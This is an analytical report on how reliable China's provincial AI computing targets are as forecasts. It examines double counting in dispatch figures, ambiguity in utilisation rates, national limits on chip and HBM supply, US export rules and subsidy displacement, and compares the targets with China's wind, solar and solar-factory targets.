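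Guizhou is also one of the few provinces whose computing target a forecaster can follow through the year. The government aimed for 190 EFLOPS by the end of 2026. By late July it had 176.57, or 93 per cent of the target, and 98.4 per cent of that capacity was for AI, according to GDN Online (2026). These figures do not show whether the capacity has customers, but the target looks sound as a forecast of construction.

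Figures for groups of regions are harder to trust. "Eastern Data, Western Computing", the central government's plan to move data processing towards cheap power in the west, has eight regional hubs. CAICT reported that these hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS in March 2025, of which 80.8 per cent, or about 174 EFLOPS, was intelligent computing. That was 23 per cent of the national figure. Internet Info Agency put the hubs' share at nearly 90 per cent in June 2026, or more than 2,100 EFLOPS. A twelvefold rise in 15 months is not credible. Shanghai, which is in the Yangtze Delta hub, alone reported 100 EFLOPS in July 2025, so the earlier figure probably covered only designated clusters inside each hub and the later one whole regions.

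### Chongqing's goal and Xinjiang's machines

The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, a draft for public comment, sets a goal of 110,000 PFLOPS (110 EFLOPS) of intelligent computing by 2027, up from 30,000 PFLOPS in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. That would be more than Shanghai reported in July 2025.

But the target is for computing power that Chongqing "dispatches", which the draft defines as all the intelligent computing that the city's hub schedules centrally, wherever the machines are. The government describes the arrangement as a shop in front and a factory behind, in which Chongqing would find the customers and centres in places such as Xinjiang, in China's far west, would do much of the computing. Officials also plan to connect the city's scheduling platform to five platforms in other provinces by 2027, up from one in 2025, and each connection could raise the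 total even if no one installs new chips.

Two regions can therefore count the same machine, and at least two cities already list machines located elsewhere. Shanghai's platform, which had more than 18,000 PFLOPS connected in July 2025, includes centres in Karamay (Xinjiang) and Changsha (Hunan). The platform in Wuxi, Jiangsu, lists 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centres, of which 524 PFLOPS are outside the city. CAICT presents both as good examples of sharing, which they may well be. But adding a platform's total to the totals of the places that host its machines can count the same machines twice.

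The overlap so far seems small. Wuxi's outside machines come to about half an EFLOPS, and some may be elsewhere in Jiangsu. Chongqing's outside machines could come to much more, but the draft does not divide the 110,000 PFLOPS (110 EFLOPS) between the city and Xinjiang. If, say, 60 EFLOPS stood in Xinjiang and Xinjiang's government counted everything on its territory, the sum of the two regions would be 60 EFLOPS too high. Forecasters can avoid this double counting by adding up only figures that count machines where they stand, not dispatch figures.

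Computing power connected to a platform is also not necessarily in use. Wuxi's platform had served 17 companies and sold 24 million yuan of computing, while the 3,555 PFLOPS of machines connected to it would cost about 1 billion yuan to buy at 300,000 yuan per PFLOPS. The sales figure is weak evidence that the machines are idle, because their owners may sell most of the computing time directly, but a forecaster should not treat the 3,555 PFLOPS as demand.

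### The building wave of 2023 to 2025

Wang, writing about China's AI bubble, dates the more than 500 proposed data-centre projects to 2023 and 2024, while Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* dates what looks like the same 500 to late 2023 and early 2024. Builders had finished at least 150 new centres by the end of 2024, according to Caiwei Chen in *MIT Technology Review*. These figures don't give a 30 per cent completion rate, because many of the other projects were less than a year old at the time and some have presumably opened since.

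Reuters found more systematic evidence in July 2025 by reviewing government procurement documents. State investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. By July 2025, that year's total had reached 12.4 billion, most of it in Xinjiang. Governments cancelled 11 projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the following 18 months, partly because there were more projects to cancel.

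Reports of idle centres had begun to appear a few months earlier. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises Caiwei Chen's report, which cites Chinese news outlets as saying that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused. Reuters reported utilisation of 20 to 30 per cent, the same range Wang gives.

A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments built computing centres without studying demand, because they expected government bodies and state firms to become the customers. Demand then shifted away from large-scale training. Sixth Tone attributes much of this shift to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model matched a leading American one at a fraction of the computing cost. Of 144 companies that had registered large models, only about a tenth were still investing in large-scale training.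 The others adapted existing models, which requires smaller centres closer to users.

Many of the new centres were in the west, far from those users. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* describes remote sites without enough fibre-optic cable or skilled staff, and provinces competing with subsidies. Shaanxi, which was not one of the chosen hubs, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. Local governments then handed out vouchers to help companies pay for computing, but Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offered more generous ones than poorer cities, which drew customers away from the places with the most idle machines.

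Sources disagree about how bad the connections were. The central government wanted delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, and the project manager told Reuters that many western facilities still missed this target. Four months later, CAICT said the hubs had basically met it for connections between them. Both claims can be true if the hubs have good links and the smaller sites around them do not.

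In early 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission began a nationwide assessment of computing centres. It tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agency would also require new projects to have a purchase agreement for their computing power and meet a minimum utilisation rate. Officials separately proposed a national cloud service to sell spare capacity, with standard connections between public centres by 2028. According to Reuters, the centres are hard to combine because many use different makes of chip.

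### Racked, allocated and effective utilisation

Many centres probably did have few customers, as the reports of idle centres claim. CAICT, which has no reason to exaggerate a problem that would embarrass its own ministry, says that loads vary widely and singles out centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms as having room to improve. But the percentages are much less reliable than their popularity suggests.

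The 80 per cent figure first appeared in Chinese media as an upper bound on the share of newly built capacity that was unused. *MIT Technology Review* kept the "up to", but the subheading of TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* drops it and gives the unused share of the country's new capacity as 80 per cent. The figure of 20 to 30 per cent comes from four unnamed Reuters sources. The two figures agree, but this is weak corroboration because both may come from the same circle of people in the industry.

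Neither figure is defined, and utilisation can be measured in at least three ways. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai computing company, distinguished three rates at an industry conference in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. The racked rate is the share of capacity that operators have installed and switched on. The allocated rate is the share that they have assigned to customers. The effective rate measures how much productive work the chips do.

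Suppose a centre has room for 1,000 PFLOPS. Its operator installs 800, so the racked rate is 80 per cent. Customers rent 480 of those, so the allocated rate is 60 per cent. Their software gets 45 per cent of the theoretical speed out of the chips, so the useful output is 216 PFLOPS. A reporter could accurately describe this centre as 80 per cent, 60 per cent, 45 per cent or 22 per cent used.

The 45 per cent in the example is realistic, and even good. A CAICT survey of operators found that training clusters reaching 40 to 50 per cent of their theoretical speed count as fairly outstanding. A full, well-run centre therefore delivers less than half its rated EFLOPS. If the unnamed sources' 20 to 30 per cent meant effective output, it was about half of good practice, but if it meant the share of chips with a customer, useful output was nearer 11 per cent of rated capacity. A forecaster who doesn't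 know which they meant could be wrong by a factor of two.

The policy thresholds have the same ambiguity. In its 2023 plan, the ministry told officials to examine new projects more closely in areas where less than half of the rack space was in use. Sixth Tone describes a goal of getting at least 60 per cent of the country's data centres online by the end of 2025, while The Strategist describes it as a utilisation rate of at least 60 per cent and compares it with the 20 to 30 per cent figure. The comparison is valid only if both percentages measure the same thing, which they probably don't.

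However, CAICT reports that Ningbo's AI supercomputing centre has run at more than 80 per cent of capacity since it opened in January 2023, and that a centre in Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, filled more than 80 per cent of its capacity within three months. These are showcase projects, and their operators probably supplied the numbers. Lichuan does at least show that a small inland centre can find customers when it offers popular models that local schools, hospitals and tourism firms can use.

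### Shortage and surplus in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, the complaint had changed to a shortage of advanced computing, which Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reported was caused by growing use of large models and AI agents. Some older and mid-range capacity was still underused because its software was incompatible or nobody had matched it with customers.

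Zheng said in November that surplus and shortage existed at the same time, and described three mismatches. Training needs large clusters, while inference can run on small groups of chips. Capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at night, and prices do not vary enough to even out the load. Customers are concentrated in places that are short of power, away from the places where it is cheap.

At the same conference, Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business said that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, and that computing rental had risen 62 per cent year on year in the first quarter. The rental figure could describe prices, volume or both. Xie's company sells computing, so he has an incentive to exaggerate demand, but Liang's report is consistent with his account.

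The best evidence on construction is a count of individual buildings by the research firm SemiAnalysis. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities and over 60 operators. It found more than 24 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity in place in September 2026, about 20 GW more with delivery dates, and about 30 GW that had only been announced. The three figures add up to about 74 GW, three times what operators had built.

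Earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. This is a bigger problem than utilisation, because moving from 20 to 80 per cent utilisation changes a forecast only fourfold. Discounting for low utilisation therefore cannot correct an estimate that starts from the wrong base.

Their count also covers all data centres, including those that do no AI work. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws 1.5 kilowatts, the official 2,185 EFLOPS would need only about 3.3 GW. Older, less efficient chips would need more, perhaps twice as much, but still well below 24 GW. Most of the capacity in the count must therefore hold ordinary servers or stand empty. Everlyn and colleagues attribute the vacancies partly to Chinese operators having built for many small customers, while AI companies want large blocks of capacity.

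Large technology companies, rather than those behind the empty centres of 2024, now do much of the building. Combined capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu reached $20 billion (about 140 billion yuan) in the second quarter of 2026. That is nearly six times the state procurement Reuters found for all of 2024, although the companies' spending covers more than AI centres. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. These firms usually know what they will use a building for before it opens. Chinese technology companies also rent capacity abroad, which no province's figures include.

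This makes a discount rate from 2024 or early 2025 a poor guide to 2026. Suppose 25 per cent of the 788 EFLOPS that existed in June 2025 were in use, or 197 EFLOPS. Applying the same rate to the 2,185 EFLOPS of June 2026 gives 546. But operators had added almost 1,400 of those EFLOPS, 64 per cent of the total, in the previous year. If the new machines ran at 60 per cent, which is a guess meant to reflect a year of shortages, and the old ones stayed at 25, about 1,035 EFLOPS would be in use, an average rate of 47 per cent. In that case, a forecaster who kept the old rate would have been too low by almost half, even though use of the older machines had not risen.

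Sixth Tone compares the centres more hopefully to the fibre-optic cable that American companies laid in the 1990s. By some estimates 85 to 95 per cent of it lay unused after the dot-com crash, but it later carried the traffic of Google and Netflix. Chips lose value much faster than cable, so the comparison suits the buildings and power connections better than the machines inside. An empty centre in Xinjiang could fill up with new chips in 2027, and a forecaster who had assumed it would stay empty would miss that capacity.

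The shortage of 2026 may not last either. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely complete a 100-megawatt facility in under 12 months. If there are enough chips to fill the new buildings, supply could overtake demand again well before the 2027 and 2030 dates in the provincial plans.

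## Regions draw on the same chips, firms and engineers

Every province that plans a computing centre buys chips from the same few suppliers, so plans that are feasible individually may not all be feasible together. A forecaster who correctly judges each plan realistic can therefore still get the national total badly wrong.

Suppose province A plans to add 60 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in a year and province B plans to add 50. At about 1,000 H100-equivalents per EFLOPS, A needs 60,000 and B needs 50,000. If the country can obtain only 80,000 that year, either province could meet its plan as long as the other bought few chips. Together they want 110,000, so the most they can build is 80 EFLOPS, 27 per cent less than the sum of their plans. In general,

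national total ≤ the smaller of (sum of regional plans) and (supply of the shared input ÷ amount needed per unit).

With several shared inputs, each sets its own ceiling, and the lowest one applies.

Because of the ceiling, if A signs a contract for 60,000 chips, B can get at most 20,000. A forecaster who raises A's completion rate on that news therefore has to cut B's. Forecasters who discount each province separately by its past record miss this connection.

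Uncertainty about supply also lowers the forecast. Suppose supply is equally likely to be 80,000 or 140,000 chips. With 80,000 chips the provinces build 80 EFLOPS, and with 140,000 they build 110, because they planned no more. The expected total is 95 EFLOPS. A forecaster who used only the average supply of 110,000 chips, exactly what the two plans require, would expect 110.

### Counting chips instead of centres

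Analysts outside China have estimated the country's supply of AI chips without using provincial figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, divides estimated sales of the leading AI chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' reports. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) concludes that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google owned about 25 per cent, or 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of around 20 million and a Chinese total of a little over 1 million.

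The 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It makes two separate estimates, one from chips that disappeared on the way to buyers outside China and one from dealers selling them inside it. Alleged cases of missing chips add up to nearly 300,000, and the paper assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of such cases. The range is wide because the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Adding the median brings China's share to about 8 per cent.

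Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips end up, whoever owns them. It estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent is in the United States. Its import data date from November 2026.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the computing power Chinese companies can get across all channels. The table is in thousands of H100-equivalents.

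| Channel | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460 | 395–570 |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 194–1,345 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904 | 560–1,100 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026 | 600–1,800 |
| Total | about 2,800 | 1,800–4,800 |

The first three channels, which cover chips inside China, come to 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of Epoch AI's world total. Adding rented capacity raises the share to 14 per cent.

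Nick Corvino's companion article in ChinaTalk starts from demand and also arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. If chips in service are busy 55 per cent of the time, meeting that demand takes 431,000. Training adds 128,000, assuming that training clusters run for four months a year, which brings the total to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and divided by that rate to get 2.8 million. The result would be 1.9 million at 30 per cent and 5.6 million at 10 per cent.

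The two ChinaTalk estimates were compared only after both were finished, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino's figure of 558,000 chips already allows for idle time, so dividing it by the share of chips in use counts some idle time twice. About 271,000 chips are in use, 237,000 for running models and a year-round average of 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by the 20 per cent share in use gives 1.4 million, about half the published figure. The 20 per cent comes from conversations and other people's estimates.

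The official count fits the supply estimates better. Officials reported 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for the end of 2025, which equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8 per cent of the world total. That is close to the 8 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI and ChinaTalk give for chips in China. The national total therefore doesn't look inflated, even if individual provinces' figures have faults.

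Analysts can sometimes check a region's figure in the same way. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had more than 125,000 PFLOPS of computing power in June 2026, 96 per cent of it for AI, according to an article on the National Bureau of Statistics' website. The AI share equals about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and estimates of cooling power to put one Huawei campus in the city at 81,000. That site alone could account for two-thirds of Hohhot's figure, which makes the figure believable. Langfang, a city near Beijing, reported 200,000 PFLOPS in September, about a tenth of the national total, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, but no comparable site estimate supports that figure yet.

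### Five per cent or 21 per cent

In September 2026 Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said that China had 21 per cent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports these figures without giving a method. The Chinese version, *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2030年中国算力有望占到全球30%* (每日经济新闻, 2026), uses the general word for computing power, not the term for AI computing.

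Most of the gap between 21 per cent and Epoch AI's figures probably comes from this wider scope. Chinese researchers have long included general-purpose servers in such comparisons. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, for example, counted them in a national total of 135 EFLOPS, which it compared with other countries' totals.

Chip type also matters because official totals for all computing power use FP32, while Epoch AI uses lower precisions. Moving to FP32 slows China's AI machines by a factor of about 8, compared with about 15 for an H100. If the rest of the world's AI chips behave like H100s, China's share of AI computing power rises from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent at FP32, and the American share falls from 72 to 66 per cent.

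Adding ordinary servers can then produce Wu's figures. AI machines made up 32 per cent of China's total computing power at the end of 2024, so about 7 of Wu's 21 percentage points for China would be AI computing. If those 7 points are 17 per cent of the world's AI computing, then AI accounts for about 39 per cent of all computing power, and American AI machines would take up 26 of Wu's 46 points for the United States. Ordinary servers would make up the other 20 American points and 14 Chinese points, which is plausible. Without the adjustment for precision, the same calculation gives American AI machines 48 points, more than Wu's figure for all American computing.

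This is a reconstruction, and Wu may have used something else. But it shows that China could have 21 per cent of all computing power while its companies own about 5 per cent of the AI chips. Rented foreign capacity probably explains little of the difference, since national totals normally cover the machines located in each country. Counting rented capacity by user instead would add about 5 percentage points to China's share of AI computing. China's AI share including rented capacity, about 14 per cent on ChinaTalk's median, is a better starting point than Wu's 21 per cent for forecasting how many large models Chinese firms can train.

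Wu also expected China's share of all computing power to reach 30 per cent by 2030 under the plan for a national computing network. China's share of AI computing, at least, does not seem to be rising. Officials counted 2,592 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of September 2026, 146 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *2026世界计算大会发布中国算力发展十大趋势* (王, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the same growth rate, about 2.5 times a year, for the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter, so a province could double its computing power in a year and still grow more slowly than the world.

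### Memory as the scarcest input

Chinese companies can make the processors for AI chips in large numbers, but they are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei's Ascend AI chips if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them.

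Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half use slower memory. Another 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled from abroad or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 use other smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use HBM made in China. The foreign stockpile will probably run out this year. Together, the chips equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship.

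Much of the national ceiling therefore depends on one company in Anhui, ChangXin (also known as CXMT), which makes most of the domestic HBM. Epoch AI uses estimates that its HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei has to share this memory with other Chinese chip designers, and Epoch AI assumes that its share will fall from 75 to 65 per cent. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2028. While memory is the limit, a province that subsidises another processor factory adds nothing to national AI computing. A forecaster would therefore learn more from ChangXin's production schedule than from most provincial plans.

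Meeting the computing targets of two of China's 31 provincial-level regions would take Huawei's entire 2026 output of chips with Chinese-made HBM. Chongqing's target for 2027 and Guizhou's for 2026 together call for about 120 EFLOPS more than in 2025. Huawei's new HBM chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the computing speed of an H100, so the two regions would need about 240,000 950DTs.

In practice, operators will use a mix of chips, and Chongqing can also meet its target by connecting machines that already exist elsewhere. The comparison shows the scale of the problem but doesn't mean that either target will fail. Guizhou was already close to its goal in July.

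Estimates of China's total supply of AI chips for 2026 vary widely. One forecast has a median of about 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of about 380,000 to 1.5 million. These figures are converted from B300-equivalents (a median of about 320,000), since the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. In that forecast, legally imported Nvidia H200s supply 60 per cent of the total and Huawei chips made in China about 25 per cent, or 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is more than four times that, probably in part because it includes so many chips with slower memory.

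The official count rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS, or 1 million H100-equivalents, in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than the forecast's median for the full year, though within its range. Operators may have switched on chips delivered in 2025, or officials may have added centres they had previously missed. If the growth is real, chips were less scarce in 2026 than the forecast suggested, partly because Huawei was using up a stockpile that it cannot easily replace.

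Chip supply looks tighter over the next two years, when memory is scarcest and provincial targets for 2027 come due. Liu Wenqiang, of a research institute under the industry ministry, said in November that intelligent computing could approach 10,000 EFLOPS by 2030. From September's level, that requires an average of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year, well above what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make from Chinese HBM in 2028. Liu's figure is still possible for 2030, because other Chinese designers would add to Huawei's output and Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for memory gives Huawei 12 to 18 million in that year alone.

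US export policy could raise the ceiling on China's AI capacity faster than any Chinese factory could. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the volume at issue under the US rule on H200 exports would, if delivered, be about four times China's domestic output for the year. Exporters have to certify that these sales will not reduce supply to American customers, so even China's permitted imports depend on demand in the rest of the world. Forecasters have to make an assumption about H200s when they set the ceiling, and that assumption can matter more than all the provincial targets combined.

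### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent AI chips in foreign data centres, which are their largest single source of computing power by ChinaTalk's median estimate. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk's figure for all this rented computing power, about 1 million H100-equivalents, is large but plausible. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million were available to rent worldwide, so Chinese companies would be using about 11 per cent of them.

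A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 puts much of this capacity at risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation), which is only about 760 H100s. Regulators count linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between them.

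Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

It is too early to know how many licences the agency will grant. If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, but provincial figures would not fall and might even improve. Companies that lost access in Malaysia would look for chips at home, and some would rent space in half-empty data centres in western China. Utilisation in those centres would rise while national AI capacity fell. The same companies would also bid against the provinces for new chips, making regional targets harder to meet.

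### Subsidies that move firms and people

Displacement is the movement of activity from one region to another with no gain for the country. Suppose a city pays a 100-engineer AI company to move there from another province. The city reports 100 more AI engineers and the company's revenue, the other province loses both, and the country's total number of engineers doesn't change.

When an AI firm moves from one region to another, the gain and the loss cancel in the national total. Summed regional targets include only the gain, because no region plans for a loss. For example, if ten provinces each plan to add 20 AI firms and expect to attract half of them from the other nine, the plans add up to 200 new firms, but the country would gain only 100.

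Displacement also distorts estimates of how well subsidies work. Suppose a subsidised province gains 100 jobs, 60 of them from a neighbouring province. The national gain is 40, but a researcher who compares the two provinces will find a difference of 160, because the subsidy raised one province's total and lowered the other's. To measure the national effect, the researcher has to follow the firms that moved or compare with places too far away to lose firms to the subsidised province.

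In China, the weaker AI firms that government venture funds backed grew fast, which suggests that local policy creates some activity rather than only moving mature firms around. But their growth doesn't show what happened in the regions that those firms, their staff or their investors might otherwise have chosen.

Other evidence points to firms and customers moving between regions. Richer cities' computing vouchers drew customers away from places with idle machines, and the funds' local investment quotas reward firms for moving. In 2025 the central government banned funds set up to attract firms from elsewhere, which suggests the practice was not rare. This evidence doesn't provide a national rate of displacement, so forecasters must use their judgement in discounting for it.

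The displacement rate also depends on what the subsidy buys. When chips are scarce, a province that pays more for them takes them from another province, so displacement is complete, but when they are plentiful, the same subsidy can add a centre that nobody would otherwise have built. Subsidies for new firms probably fall in between, since a city can persuade some engineers to start companies but cannot quickly train many more.

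Regions also share the engineers who can make Chinese chips work well. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describe how Huawei sent teams to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to adapt their software to its chips. But Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run for DeepSeek's R2 model. A county that opens a centre with Huawei's Ascend chips will compete for the same specialists, and large customers will usually come first.

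Moving chips or people can sometimes raise national AI capacity. Blablová and Rahman argue that China's domestic chips are spread among dozens of developers, leaving too few in any one place to train leading models. Pooling the chips of small county centres at one site would therefore raise national capacity even with no new chips.

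## How local ambition fared as a forecast in solar power and electric cars

China's provincial wind and solar targets added up to more than the national goal, as regional AI targets usually do. By 2025 the country had built far more than either, so a forecaster who had discounted the provincial targets in 2022 would have been less accurate. Planned output from solar and electric-car factories also far exceeded what firms could sell at the time, but much of the missing demand came years later. In chipmaking, however, one of the largest local projects never produced a chip.

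### Wind and solar power on the grid

In December 2020 Xi Jinping set a goal of at least 1,200 gigawatts (GW) of wind and solar capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *China Hits Xi Jinping’s Renewable Power Target Six Years Early* (2024). China had 536 GW at the end of 2020, so the goal required adding about 66 GW a year. Builders had already been adding about 70 GW a year, according to Carbon Brief's *What do China's gigantic wind and solar bases mean for its climate* (2022). The goal was a climate promise to other countries, so the government had good reason to pick a number it was sure to reach.

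The provinces' plans for 2021 to 2025 pointed much higher. Xue's *China seen accelerating wind, solar power installation under 5-year plan* reported that the central government had published no 2025 target, but that 30 provinces' plans suggested the country would pass the 2030 goal about five years early.

Two groups of analysts added up the plans. A Carbon Brief guest post calculated how much capacity each province would have to add to meet all its targets, including the giant wind and solar bases that the central government was planning, mostly in deserts. This method should count a project only once, even if it appears in both a provincial and a national plan. The additions came to 570 GW, which would bring the total to more than 1,100 GW by 2025. Less than three months later, S&P Global's *China's renewables 14th Five-Year Plan* (2022) put the sum of the provincial targets at 1,263 GW.

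The research group Global Energy Monitor counted individual energy projects instead of targets. Its *China poised to double wind and solar capacity* lists about 379 GW of large solar farms and 371 GW of wind farms that developers had announced, were preparing or were building. The Star's *China on track to blow past Xi’s clean power goal* (2023) reported the group's estimate that these projects would probably bring China's total wind and solar capacity to 1,371 GW by 2025.

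The actual figure for the end of 2025 was 1,840 GW, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). The first row of the table is based on equal additions every year from 2020 to 2030.

| Basis of the estimate | Published | End of 2025 (GW) | Below actual by | Year of passing 1,200 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National goal | December 2020 | 868 | 53% | 2030 |
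| Provincial and central plans | May 2022 | over 1,100 | 40% | 2026 |
| Provincial targets | July 2022 | 1,263 | 31% | 2025 |
| List of projects | June 2023 | 1,371 | 25% | 2025 |
| Actual | | 1,840 | | July 2024 |

The provincial sum was a better forecast than the national goal of when China would pass 1,200 GW. If the provinces had added their 727 GW evenly over five years, China would have passed that level in the middle of 2025, about a year later than it did. The national goal was off by more than six years. The provincial sum was less accurate about how much capacity would be added. China added about 1,300 GW in those five years, and the provinces had planned only 56 per cent of that.

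Provincial targets probably proved too low mainly because the price of panels fell. Officials wrote the targets in 2021 and early 2022. Panel prices then halved in 2023 and fell by another 25 per cent in 2024, according to *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The fall reached every province at once, so nearly all of them aimed too low. iGDP's *China’s Renewable Ambition* (2025) finds that many provinces had met their 2025 targets by 2024, and that Zhejiang, Anhui, Fujian and Chongqing had already met their 2030 ones. Errors in provincial AI targets may be just as closely linked, but those targets won't necessarily be too low.

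Wind and solar targets also avoid most of the problems with AI targets. A gigawatt means much the same in Gansu as in Guangdong, and a wind farm stands in one province. Many of the targets came with named projects. The central government's first list of bases covered 97 GW, and builders started work on 75 GW of it in 2021. Even so, capacity on the grid overstates use. Wind and solar made up 47.3 per cent of China's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 22 per cent of its electricity that year, largely because the sun and wind are intermittent.

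China may not exceed its targets by as much in the next five years. *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?* (Patel and Liu, 2026) reports a new national goal of 2,800 GW by 2030. Meeting it takes about 190 GW a year, less than half of the more than 430 GW China added in 2025. But *News on 2026* (Bernreuter Research, 2026) reports that solar installation crashed in the middle of 2025 and began to recover only in the third quarter of 2026. The industry association expects 180 to 240 GW of new solar capacity in 2026, down from a record 317 GW, according to *China's Solar Growth to Slow Amid Rising Overseas Demand* (OPIS, 2026). A forecaster who assumes that China always builds far more than its targets is relying on years when panel prices were collapsing.

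### Two gluts in solar factories

Local governments also backed solar panel factories. *The role and incentives of Chinese local governments in solar PV overinvestment* attributes the first wave of support to officials who sought GDP growth because they wanted promotion. Provinces with an industrial base and ports, such as Jiangsu, moved first, and many other local governments then copied them without coordination. By August 2012 more than 300 cities were trying to develop a solar industry, an energy official said in China Daily's *Photovoltaic industry powering ahead* (2012).

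Fischer (2012) wrote in a column for a German development institute that Chinese solar manufacturers were reportedly planning to expand their capacity to 69 GW in 2012, while world demand in 2011 was about 27.4 GW. Fischer warned that the industry's numbers were confusing, as some reports put world production of solar cells in 2011 at 29.6 GW and others put China's production alone at 37 GW.

Chinese solar manufacturers exported 90 per cent of their output, so they suffered badly when European governments cut solar subsidies and the United States imposed duties. Officials said 80 per cent of polysilicon plants, which make the raw material for cells, had shut by August 2012. That October, Li Junfeng of the planning agency's energy research institute said at least half of China's panel capacity would have to close, according to Physics Today's *China's solar industry suffering from oversupply*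 (2012). Hundreds of firms stopped operating, and two of the largest, Suntech and LDK, collapsed in 2013.

In response, the cabinet said in December 2012 that it would encourage mergers and stop local leaders from propping up their own producers, according to AP's *China to overhaul struggling solar panel industry* (2012). The central government also created customers by raising the national target for solar panels installed by 2015. The target rose from 5 GW to 10 GW in June 2011, then to 15, 21 and finally 40 GW in December 2012, according to CleanTechnica's *China's New Solar Target* (2012). Anyone who judged the factory plans against the original 5 GW would have used a target that Beijing later raised eightfold, partly because the factories existed.

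The second glut began after China's 2020 climate pledges. Local governments offered solar firms land, tax breaks and finance, and CSIS attributes much of the excess capacity to these incentives. In 2025 Chinese factories could make 1,089 GW of panels but made 574.5 GW, or 53 per cent of capacity, according to OPIS. Installations worldwide reached 664 GW, according to Enerdata's *The new Global Reality for PV Module Manufacturers* (2026).

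| Year | Chinese factory capacity (GW a year) | World demand (GW a year) | Capacity ÷ demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 69, planned | 27.4, in 2011 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 1,089, built | 664 | 1.6 |

Adding factories in other countries raises the 2025 ratio to 2.2.

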